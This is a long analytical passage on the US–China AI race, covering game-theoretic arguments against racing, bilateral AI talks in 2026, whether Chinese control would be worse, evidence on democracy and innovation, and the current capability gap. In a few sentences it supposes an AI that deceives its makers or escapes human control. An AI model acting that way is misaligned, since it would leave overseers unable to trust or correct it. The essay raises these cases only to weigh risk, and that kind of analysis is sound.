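A commenter on the essay suggests that the two camps really disagree about whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. The commenter guesses Amodei sees a 5 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, but a 50 to 75 percent chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably want to race, but would want to stop if the two figures were swapped.

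### How the case for racing may defeat itself

One can also argue against racing without taking a view on how hard AI is to control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of those who want to race and ask what else follows from them. Their argument has six steps.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If it wouldn't, coming second would be tolerable.
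2. States know this, and they care about their own survival above all. If they didn't know it, the United States would have no rival to race against.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might go to war to stop it.
4. The advantage could be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise other states would keep up. But fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.
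5. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so even a successful project could end American democracy.
6. Given these dangers, each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence, and will race only if it expects the other to.

In the third and most original step, Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. It would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished. They cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

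They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case there would be no race. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs vast amounts of electricity and equipment. Or its rivals might hold back because they still expected to win, which would require a very close race. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because a race that close would leave no time for the safety work he hopes a two-year lead would allow. Spying could reassure China by letting it keep up, but that would eliminate the lead.

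The best reply is that China's leaders may take superintelligence seriously enough to fund laboratories but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear power over it. Governments have attacked other countries' weapons programmes, as Israel did when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but they have chosen targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and decided against it. An attack on American data centres would be far riskier, and Chinese leaders would have to order it based on a prediction about software. This makes war less likely than the six steps suggest, but the danger would increase as the predictions became more convincing.

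The argument also doesn't apply to milder policies. Someone can support chip controls because they make repression or cyberattacks harder, without believing that superintelligence will decide everything. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. So their argument counts more against Aschenbrenner's plan and the hope of an "eternal 1991" than against everyone who wants democracies to stay ahead.

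### Whether the two governments can trust each other

Katzke and Futerman call the race a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people who dislike the race think it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with numbers like these, where higher is better and the American result comes first.

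| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the two mixed results in the opposite order. Read in the usual way, it would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which is not the situation they describe.)

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same. But that threshold depends heavily on the 0, the payoff for holding back while China races. Katzke and Futerman assume that for any state, being at a rival's mercy is among the worst possible outcomes. If the 0 becomes −50, the United States should hold back only if it is more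 than about 86 percent sure that China will too. A trust dilemma can therefore be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

They give another example that shows what trust would have to achieve. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it will go ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent, the United States would do better to stop.

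The example also depends on treating Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. Then stopping is better, even without inspections, for anyone who thinks extinction is more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view of this kind during the Second World War. When it seemed that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity.

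Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This now looks doubtful, because the American companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, and they use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it harder to establish what each company was using them for.

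The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. According to Fudan University, they agreed in November 2023 to hold a dialogue and met for the first round in Geneva in May 2024. A year later, the talks had produced little beyond a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on new talks in Beijing in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson says that the two countries, as leading AI powers, need to work together to develop and govern the technology.

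In September 2026 the two presidents met in Washington and formally established the dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The difference is mostly one of wording, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government has agreed to limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

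Two months later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American aims, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

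Katzke and Futerman say that a public promise is a fairly weak way for a state to bind itself, and this promise is weaker than most. VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It also covers only how armies use AI, so it doesn't limit what laboratories build. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

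The competition has become fiercer. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, one of the loopholes Anthropic had wanted to close. China threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported warm words at the summit but no major breakthrough. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

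The talks with China can fairly be compared to the direct line that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The line made accidental war less likely, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than two decades. However, the two countries also signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing on the line. The talks show that rivals can discuss accidents while they compete, but they are not yet evidence that either would stop competing.

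### A race without a finishing line

Talk of winning may rest on a poor analogy. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison became rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers.

Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. But when the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals just had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. He expects a country two years behind in AI to have slightly worse AI rather than none. If he is right, the question of whether democracies will win is badly posed, because the competition has no final winner.

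He makes an exception for a sudden leap, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes a lead of centuries. But he doubts that anyone could keep control of an AI that changed so fast. He objects mainly to people who dismiss the danger of losing control because AI is an ordinary technology, but reject any delay because America must win the race. He finds these positions inconsistent, because a delay would do little harm if AI is ordinary, and people should worry a lot about control if it isn't.

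This is a good argument against that combination of views, but a lead in a technology can change which countries dominate others even if the race has no finish line. Many countries eventually had steam engines, but Britain had them early. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamers towed warships up Chinese rivers and attacked places that sailing ships could not easily reach. China ceded Hong Kong Island and didn't get it back for 155 years. A lead of a few decades in an ordinary technology was enough to bring this about, and if AI speeds up other research, a lead of a few years might have a similar effect.

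The sudden leap also looks more plausible than it did in 2023, when Alexander was sceptical because a shortage of compute often limits progress. AI systems now do part of the research at the leading laboratories. In 2025 Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI drives a race between the United States and China.

Transformer traces the race story to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that rules on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests used the same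 argument.

Companies have used the idea of a race between regimes to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America must sell China fewer chips to win, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since the idea fits both recommendations, it doesn't help a government much in choosing between them.

Transformer bases its account on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and others. They argue that the race story also misrepresents China. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI throughout industry, partly to cope with an ageing population, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project, as it would probably need to do to seriously try to build AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because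 it could be self-fulfilling. Trump's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that this made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

But the race story has some basis. Several heads of Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek's, have said they want to build AGI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators also speak of a global AI race, and say that Washington sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They point to China's partnerships with 28 countries. This is still a competition for power, though it sounds like a race to spread AI rather than to reach superintelligence first.

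Even China's more modest language about AI isn't entirely reassuring. Transformer cites an article in which the country's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and takes this as a sign that Beijing doesn't see AI as a decisive weapon. But Britain used steamships to help defeat China in the First Opium War, so Chinese officials have good reason to think it matters who gets such a technology first.

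### Would Chinese control be worse?

Those who call for an American victory usually assume that a Chinese one would be worse. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025), a user of the online forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had written a justification for this assumption. He is neither American nor Chinese, and wanted to know what life would be like for a foreigner under either country's AI. He questions whether an American victory would help anyone outside America, but does not forecast who will win.

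Aschenbrenner answers that democracies can correct their mistakes, and some commenters on the forum give an example. If AI took most people's jobs, American voters could demand a completely different economic policy at the next election, and perhaps again at later ones, before anything became permanent. Chinese citizens would have to hope that the Communist Party changed its mind. One commenter argues that the Party would share the wealth more fairly, but another points out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry.

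China's record gives stronger reasons for fear. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region may amount to crimes against humanity. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police there and found that the system behind it directed officers to investigate people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity or seldom using the front door. The system needed many officers to collect information and visit homes, and more capable AI could do much of that work. In Hong Kong, which China had promised a high degree of autonomy until 2047, the authorities have jailed dozens of opposition politicians under a 2020 security law.

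Scott Alexander thinks such evidence tells us little about a world with superintelligence. Alexander argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps out of fear of a revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to do so. He adds that in a world of enormous wealth, any leader who wasn't a sadist could let people enjoy it. But fear isn't the only reason governments interfere in people's lives. China's 2021 limit of about three hours of online games a week for children, for example, wasn't meant to prevent a revolt. A ruler who wanted to improve people's characters would have far better tools for it after such a victory, and nobody could stop him.

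All this concerns what China would do with AI that it controlled. If the main danger is that nobody controls it, the comparison with the United States could favor China. The political scientist Victor Shih, who studies China's leadership, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that a party so intent on keeping power might restrain AI sooner than an American government would. On this view, the Party's intolerance of rivals, which makes its rule frightening, would also make it more careful with AI that could escape human control and become a rival.

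Some signs suggest that Beijing is willing to put other goals ahead of speed. Chinese courts have ruled for workers whose employers fired them to use AI instead. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China wants to build its own. But building its own chips could equally be preparation for a longer race.

A government also can't stop a danger it doesn't hear about. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who noticed that a model was deceiving its makers would have to report it privately and hope that officials wanted to know. American engineers can resign and go to the press, and several have. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, publicly called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.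 No Chinese legislator could safely make such a demand against the Party's wishes. But Congress hasn't done what she asked, and warnings are of limited use if the government doesn't act on them.

A reply to Tomás B. also notes that China has far fewer organisations working on the dangers of superintelligence. The gap is real, but in 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), joined leading Western researchers in calling for limits on AI that could copy or improve itself without human approval.

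Shih's argument therefore gives people who mainly fear losing control of AI a reason to worry less about a Chinese lead, though not a strong reason to want one. It offers no reassurance to people who mainly fear what a government would do with AI that obeyed it.

Policymakers rarely face a choice between American and Chinese AI. As another reply to Tomás B. points out, a more realistic choice is whether Chinese AI follows American AI by 6 to 12 months or by 3 to 6 months. Someone can be quite sure that Chinese control of the world would be terrible and still doubt that a few extra months of lead are worth a more dangerous race.

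## Whether open societies innovate faster, and whether AI changes that

Economists have tested whether free countries invent more than unfree ones, using data from more than a hundred countries, and found less support for the idea than one might expect. Popper's case for free criticism and Acemoglu and Robinson's case for open markets both imply it. If the idea is right, China should fall behind whenever it runs out of foreign ideas to copy.

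### Democracy, patents and growth

Marginal Revolution's *Is innovation democracy's unique advantage?* (2018), a post on an economics blog, quotes Rui Tang and Shiping Tang, who argue that democracy's unique advantage in growth comes from the effect of liberty on innovation, and that this matters most once a country has to grow by innovating. The blogger agrees but doubts that the claim is easy to prove.

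A snapshot of the world fits the claim fairly well. According to a blog post from the LSE, non-democracies have materially lower innovation scores than democracies. China and Vietnam score well above the trend, however, while India and Indonesia, which the post counts as democracies, score poorly. (V-Dem would not count India, which makes the pattern a little tidier.)

But a comparison of countries at a single point in time can't rule out that innovation leads to democracy, rather than the other way around. New industries might create an educated middle class that then demands the vote, roughly as Fukuyama describes South Korea. The comparison would show the same correlation in either case.

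Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tried to get around this by following 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that didn't. If patents rise by 30 percent in both groups, the estimated effect of democracy is zero. They looked at the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, and their originality, which usually means how wide a range of fields a patent draws on. They found no direct positive effect of democracy on any of the three.

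Other researchers disagree. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, with a different statistical method for isolating the effect of democracy. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) lists that paper among those that find a positive effect, and suggests that results conflict because the effect is indirect. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim use 1,278 yearly observations from 121 countries to compare two routes from democracy to innovation. One runs through property rights, stable money and light regulation, and the other through people's freedom to look for information and express ideas. They find that democracy helps mainly through the second. Separating the two makes sense because they don't always occur together. Singapore, for example,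 is one of the most pro-market countries in the world but censors heavily.

This result supports Popper's view over Hayek's, and it is a bad sign for China, which has adopted markets but not free speech. But it is only a correlation, and countries with free media differ from censored ones in many other ways. Censors who block political news may also leave technical papers alone.

Patents are also a poor measure of innovation, because a new drug and a slightly different bottle cap can each count as one patent. For years Chinese local governments paid companies to file patents, and China now accounts for nearly half of the world's applications. The Soviet Union mostly gave its inventors certificates instead of patents. A new democracy may rewrite its patent law or join a trade agreement that requires stronger protection, which can raise the count even if nobody is inventing more. Counting citations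 helps to separate important patents from trivial ones, but it misses what AI companies keep secret, including much of what they know about training frontier models. Most countries that became democratic in these decades, such as Mongolia, were also far from the technological frontier, so their patent counts are weak evidence about who will build superintelligence.

Economists have better data on growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and identified 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They found that income usually dips shortly before a country becomes democratic, presumably because economic crises help to bring down dictators. Because of this dip, researchers who look at growth rates may credit democracy with a recovery that would have happened anyway, while those who look at income levels may underestimate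 democracy's effect because new democracies start from a low point.

Acemoglu, James Robinson and their co-authors deal with the dip in three ways. They control for each country's income in earlier years. They compare new democracies with non-democracies whose incomes had recently followed a similar path. They also use regional waves of democratization, such as the one in Eastern Europe in 1989, because a country that follows its neighbours is less likely to be reacting to its own economy. All three methods give similar estimates, with a country about 20 to 25 percent richer 25 years after becoming a democracy than it would otherwise have been.

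A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is a little over 0.7 percentage points a year, which matters in the long run but adds less than 4 percent over five years. Acemoglu and colleagues also trace the gain mostly to investment, schooling and health rather than to new inventions. They warn that if North Korea became a democracy by their definition, it would come to resemble Bangladesh or Nepal rather than South Korea. Eberhardt, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, shows that the result is sensitive to dropping a few observations. When he allows the effect to differ between countries, he still finds a robust benefit, but about half as large.

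*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) raises a more serious problem with applying this to China. It uses similar methods on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, but divides them into democracies, autocracies and hybrids, which combine elements of both. In its preferred estimate, a hybrid regime that permanently becomes a democracy ends up 24 percent richer, and one that permanently becomes an autocracy ends up 18 percent richer. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the table is clear.) Each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so the gap between them means little. Under this classification, almost half of the observations that Acemoglu and colleagues treated as non-democratic were hybrids. Some of democracy's apparent advantage over autocracy may therefore be an advantage over hybrids, and a full autocracy such as China may lose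 less economically by lacking elections than Acemoglu's results suggest.

Official statistics may hide some of autocracy's harm to growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with the brightness of countries at night in satellite images. He estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy that reported 5.4 percent growth would actually have grown 4 percent, and studies that relied on official figures would underestimate democracy's effect on growth.

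*Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025) reports economic costs in US states where democracy weakened, but no effect on their exports. This evidence is useful because US states, unlike most new democracies, belong to an economy at the technological frontier. But none of these growth studies shows that autocracies can't innovate at that frontier.

### How repression can pay for innovation

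Even if autocracy discourages most kinds of innovation, AI could be an exception because it is so useful to autocrats. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) test this idea on facial recognition in China. They ask whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, whether that AI reduces later unrest, and whether the police contracts make the companies more innovative.

The researchers combined data on unrest, government contracts and software in China. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. They then matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies with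 the software each had registered with the government.

They found that police buy more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause, such as a local economic boom, so the economists also used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether residents of a particular city gather too, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. Using only the unrest they could predict this way, the economists found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

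The weather also provides a test of whether the technology works. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had more facial recognition, and half the effect where they had more of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local government.

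To measure innovation, Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years, each company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies that won contracts from other public agencies in places with as much unrest gained less, which suggests that the police provided something the other agencies did not. This was probably data, since a company that learns to recognise faces from police video can use what it has learned in a shop. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

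This is strong evidence that repression can support innovation, but the innovation is modest. A count of registered products gives a routine new release the same weight as a breakthrough, and the economists call most of these products "micro-inventions". An algorithm sorted the software by type of customer, with a median accuracy of 72 percent. The economists don't claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation, and they accept that the risk of expropriation could outweigh the benefit. Democratic governments can also support innovation as customers, as the American military research agency DARPA did for the internet.

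The result for facial recognition may not extend to frontier language models. A government has far more useful pictures of its citizens' faces than any company could gather, but it has no such monopoly on text, and police contracts can't supply advanced chips. The party's fear of unrest creates demand for facial recognition, but it makes chatbots more expensive to build, because a chatbot can say things the party doesn't want people to read. Since 2023, China has required the makers of public chatbots to make sure their output upholds "core socialist values". The police might want language models to read intercepted messages, but DeepSeek became famous for models that write code and solve maths problems, and demand for those doesn't depend on unrest.

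### What counts of research papers can show

By one prominent measure, China has overtaken the United States in research while remaining an autocracy, which suggests that openness is not necessary for good science. The measure comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, which counts how many of the most-cited 10 percent of papers in each technology each country produced over five years. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in ASPI's own outlet The Strategist, reports that in the 2026 update China came first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025. It had led in 66 the year before, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). Coughter, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, notes that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007, and that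 China led in 57 of them from 2019 to 2023.

China did not become freer over those years, and it became more repressive under Xi Jinping. So a country evidently doesn't need political freedom to produce a great deal of well-cited research. But ASPI's latest update describes India, a democracy, as making remarkable progress and European countries as losing ground, so it doesn't show autocracies in general overtaking democracies. The two countries that are gaining, China and India, have the largest populations in the world, and ASPI counts total papers, not papers per person.

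ASPI itself treats these papers as an early sign of what a country will be able to do, not a measure of what it can do now. For example, China took the lead in highly cited papers on chip design and manufacture in ASPI's 2024 update, yet Amodei's 2026 claim that it was still several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity is plausible. Much of what TSMC's engineers know about making chips has not been published.

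Another problem with citations is that researchers tend to cite their compatriots. In *Paper Tiger?* (2024), the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found that this tendency is stronger in China than in any other major country. After correcting for it, they ranked China fourth in the world in science, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their ranking covers science in general rather than the technologies on ASPI's list, but a similar correction would probably shrink China's lead in those too.

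For AI in particular, counting papers understates American research. The leading American laboratories used to publish their most important methods but now often keep them secret. A method that puts OpenAI six months ahead may therefore add nothing to the American count, while a Chinese university paper that slightly improves a published method adds to China's. ASPI's numbers are good evidence that China has a very large and capable research workforce, but it is hard to tell from them which country has the best unpublished ideas.

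### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that new technologies change the balance of power mainly through diffusion, their spread through the whole economy, and that people who count inventions are looking at the wrong thing. He is writing about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry but take decades to raise productivity. Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories didn't gain much from electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged the factories around the new machines.

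A more traditional explanation is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits. Ding compares the two explanations across three industrial revolutions.

| Period | Country with the more celebrated achievements | Country that spread the general technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | France, in science and elite engineering schools | Britain, in iron machinery | Britain became the leading industrial power |
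| 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | United States, in machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in consumer electronics and memory chips | United States, in computers | Japan failed to overtake the United States |

In each case, Ding gives much of the credit to education that produced many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build and repair machines. American colleges later trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and after the Second World War they set up computer science departments faster than Japanese universities did.

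The more open country won the first two of these contests, so Kroenig could cite them as support for his theory. The third fits his theory less well, because Japan and the United States were both democracies but differed greatly in how widely they used computers. Three cases can't prove Ding's theory, but they suggest that a country's form of government is not the main influence on diffusion.

Ding is sceptical about China. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he uses an international index to compare countries' ability to invent with their ability to spread inventions. China ranked about 14th on average for invention, but only about 47th for diffusion. He compares China with the Soviet Union, which impressed foreigners with its scientific achievements but didn't get new technology into ordinary factories.

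The index predates modern chatbots, which people can use without buying a new machine, and China seems to be doing better now. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) quotes an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, says that AI products had more than 500 million Chinese users by June 2026. Chinese factories install about half of the world's new industrial robots. Under its AI+ Initiative, the government aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

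Such targets can mislead. An official who must report 70 percent adoption may count every office that has installed a chatbot, even if nobody uses it. The number of users doesn't measure productivity either, because some uses, such as asking for a recipe, don't make businesses more efficient. But even if China is still weak at diffusion, the causes are things an autocracy can improve, such as engineering education and business software. Ding's argument therefore gives democracies little reason to feel safe. It is more useful as a warning to Americans against assuming that the country with the best model will gain the most from AI.

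Ding's theory would matter much less if AI soon did most of the work of fitting AI into businesses. Human engineers have to learn how to fit a new tool into an old factory, and training enough of them takes a generation. If copies of an AI could do that job, a country with enough compute might avoid the decades that electricity took to spread. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this work, so Ding's cases are poor evidence about how long AI would then take to spread.

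### Whether AI suits central control

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn the old advantage of open societies into a handicap. Much like Hayek, he argued that twentieth-century dictatorships fell behind because nobody could process so much information in one place. But machine learning works better with more data, so Harari thought a government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's records in one database could develop much better algorithms than a society with partial records of a million. For instance, a state could order everyone to have their DNA sequenced and share the results with its medical researchers.

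Facial recognition in China fits this prediction, since police data seems to have helped companies improve their products. Language models fit it badly, because laboratories trained them largely on text that anyone could collect from the internet. American companies also hold huge amounts of personal data without help from an autocratic government. And data can stay scattered even in an autocracy. Chinese ministries, provinces and companies guard their records from one another, much as Soviet ministries resisted Glushkov's computer network. Beijing set up a National Data Administration in 2023 partly to make them share.

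The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that more data would help autocrats much. *Spirals of Delusion*, their 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, argues that people lie to dictators, as Chinese officials did during the Great Leap Forward. An AI system trained on false reports will repeat them and make them seem objective, so it won't give an autocrat the honest picture he may hope for. If he punishes the wrong people as a result, everyone else becomes more careful about what they reveal, and the next version learns from even worse data. The three also fear that AI will deepen political divisions in democracies.

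The political scientist Eddie Yang found some support for this in an experiment with Chinese censorship data. The more that past repression had led people to hide their views, the less accurately AI could identify posts to censor. Data from freer societies improved its accuracy, so a censor can benefit from free speech in other countries.

These findings don't contradict AI-tocracy. Facial recognition can identify a protester even if he hides what he thinks of the party, but it is much harder to predict what people want when they are afraid to say so. A ruler can also be badly informed while his country's laboratories do excellent work. An engineer at DeepSeek can check whether a model has solved a maths problem or written a program that runs, without relying on anyone to risk telling the truth. Farrell, Newman and Wallace therefore give a good reason to expect an autocrat to *use* AI badly,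 but only a weak reason to expect slow progress in building it. A badly informed ruler with powerful AI might still endanger other countries by starting a war that a better informed one would avoid.

Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, thinks that open societies are at a disadvantage for another reason. When he says that China will "rule" AI, he means that it will govern AI, not invent faster. He describes a West where scientists' warnings have no effect, legislators are slow, the public suspects that company heads who ask for regulation want a cartel, and the American president dismisses the danger as a hoax. He argues that no Western institution can control a system that escapes its limits, but that China's Communist Party can and will, because it tolerates no rival.

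Victor Shih's suggestion that the party might restrain AI sooner than an American government is similar but more cautious. Gardels's main evidence is the article by Chen, the minister of state security. It lists threats such as hostile forces spreading political rumours with deepfakes, hackers attacking Chinese infrastructure, and foreign intelligence agencies stealing secrets. The list shows that the party takes seriously the threat of people using AI against it, but it is little evidence that the party knows how to control a system that pursues its own aims. A government's power to stop a laboratory's work doesn't give engineers the knowledge to predict how a superintelligence will behave.

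His argument also complicates fears of a Chinese victory, because if the party controls AI companies as firmly as he says, it will probably slow them down at times. Open societies would then be more likely to build transformative AI first but, on his account, less likely to keep control of it.

### One large autocracy

Averages across countries are a poor guide to China, which differs from the average autocracy in almost every way that matters for AI, including size. A democracy could have more productive researchers and still produce less research in total, and only the total matters in a race. Suppose, generously, that democracy makes each researcher 20 percent more productive, matching Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of its effect on income. China could make up for this by employing 20 percent more researchers than the United States, and it already employs considerably more than that.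 The comparison is crude, because a few hundred exceptional people may matter more in AI than a million competent ones.

China's policies have varied widely under one party. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts how Mao persecuted scientists and closed schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. After 1978, Deng Xiaoping made science and technology the driving force of development. In 1984, an engineer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his partners founded the country's first private computer company, which soon overtook state efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters. Throughout these reforms, the party kept strict control of the media and universities and allowed no independent political organisation. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that lasting success requires a society strong enough to restrain the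 state. Bequelin finds little sign of such a society in China, yet the country's economy has grown roughly a hundredfold in four decades.

The change from Mao to Deng made a far larger difference to Chinese science than 20 percent. Deng made that change without elections, and a future leader could reverse it without voters being able to stop him. This risk may be the most important way regime type affects China's prospects. Democracies are less likely to close their universities for a decade, but that gives them little advantage over China while its leaders want to build as many universities as they can.

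China may still be worse at originating ideas than at developing them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chinese laboratories have since contributed important methods, especially for training and running models cheaply, but they have mostly worked within an approach that Americans pioneered. Nobody knows how well they would do if they had to find the next approach themselves, because they have never been far enough ahead to need to.

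China can benefit from American openness without copying it, because others can easily read an open society's discoveries. Google, for example, published the transformer for anyone to use. American laboratories have begun to publish less, which can reduce this benefit. But outside researchers can't criticise methods they haven't seen, so the laboratories also lose some of the criticism that, if Karl Popper was right, made open societies good at science.

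## How far American AI is ahead of Chinese AI, and why

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Other reports describe the gap as nearly closed. These claims often concern the same models but rest on different measurements.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures it by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score eight months earlier, at the end of March.

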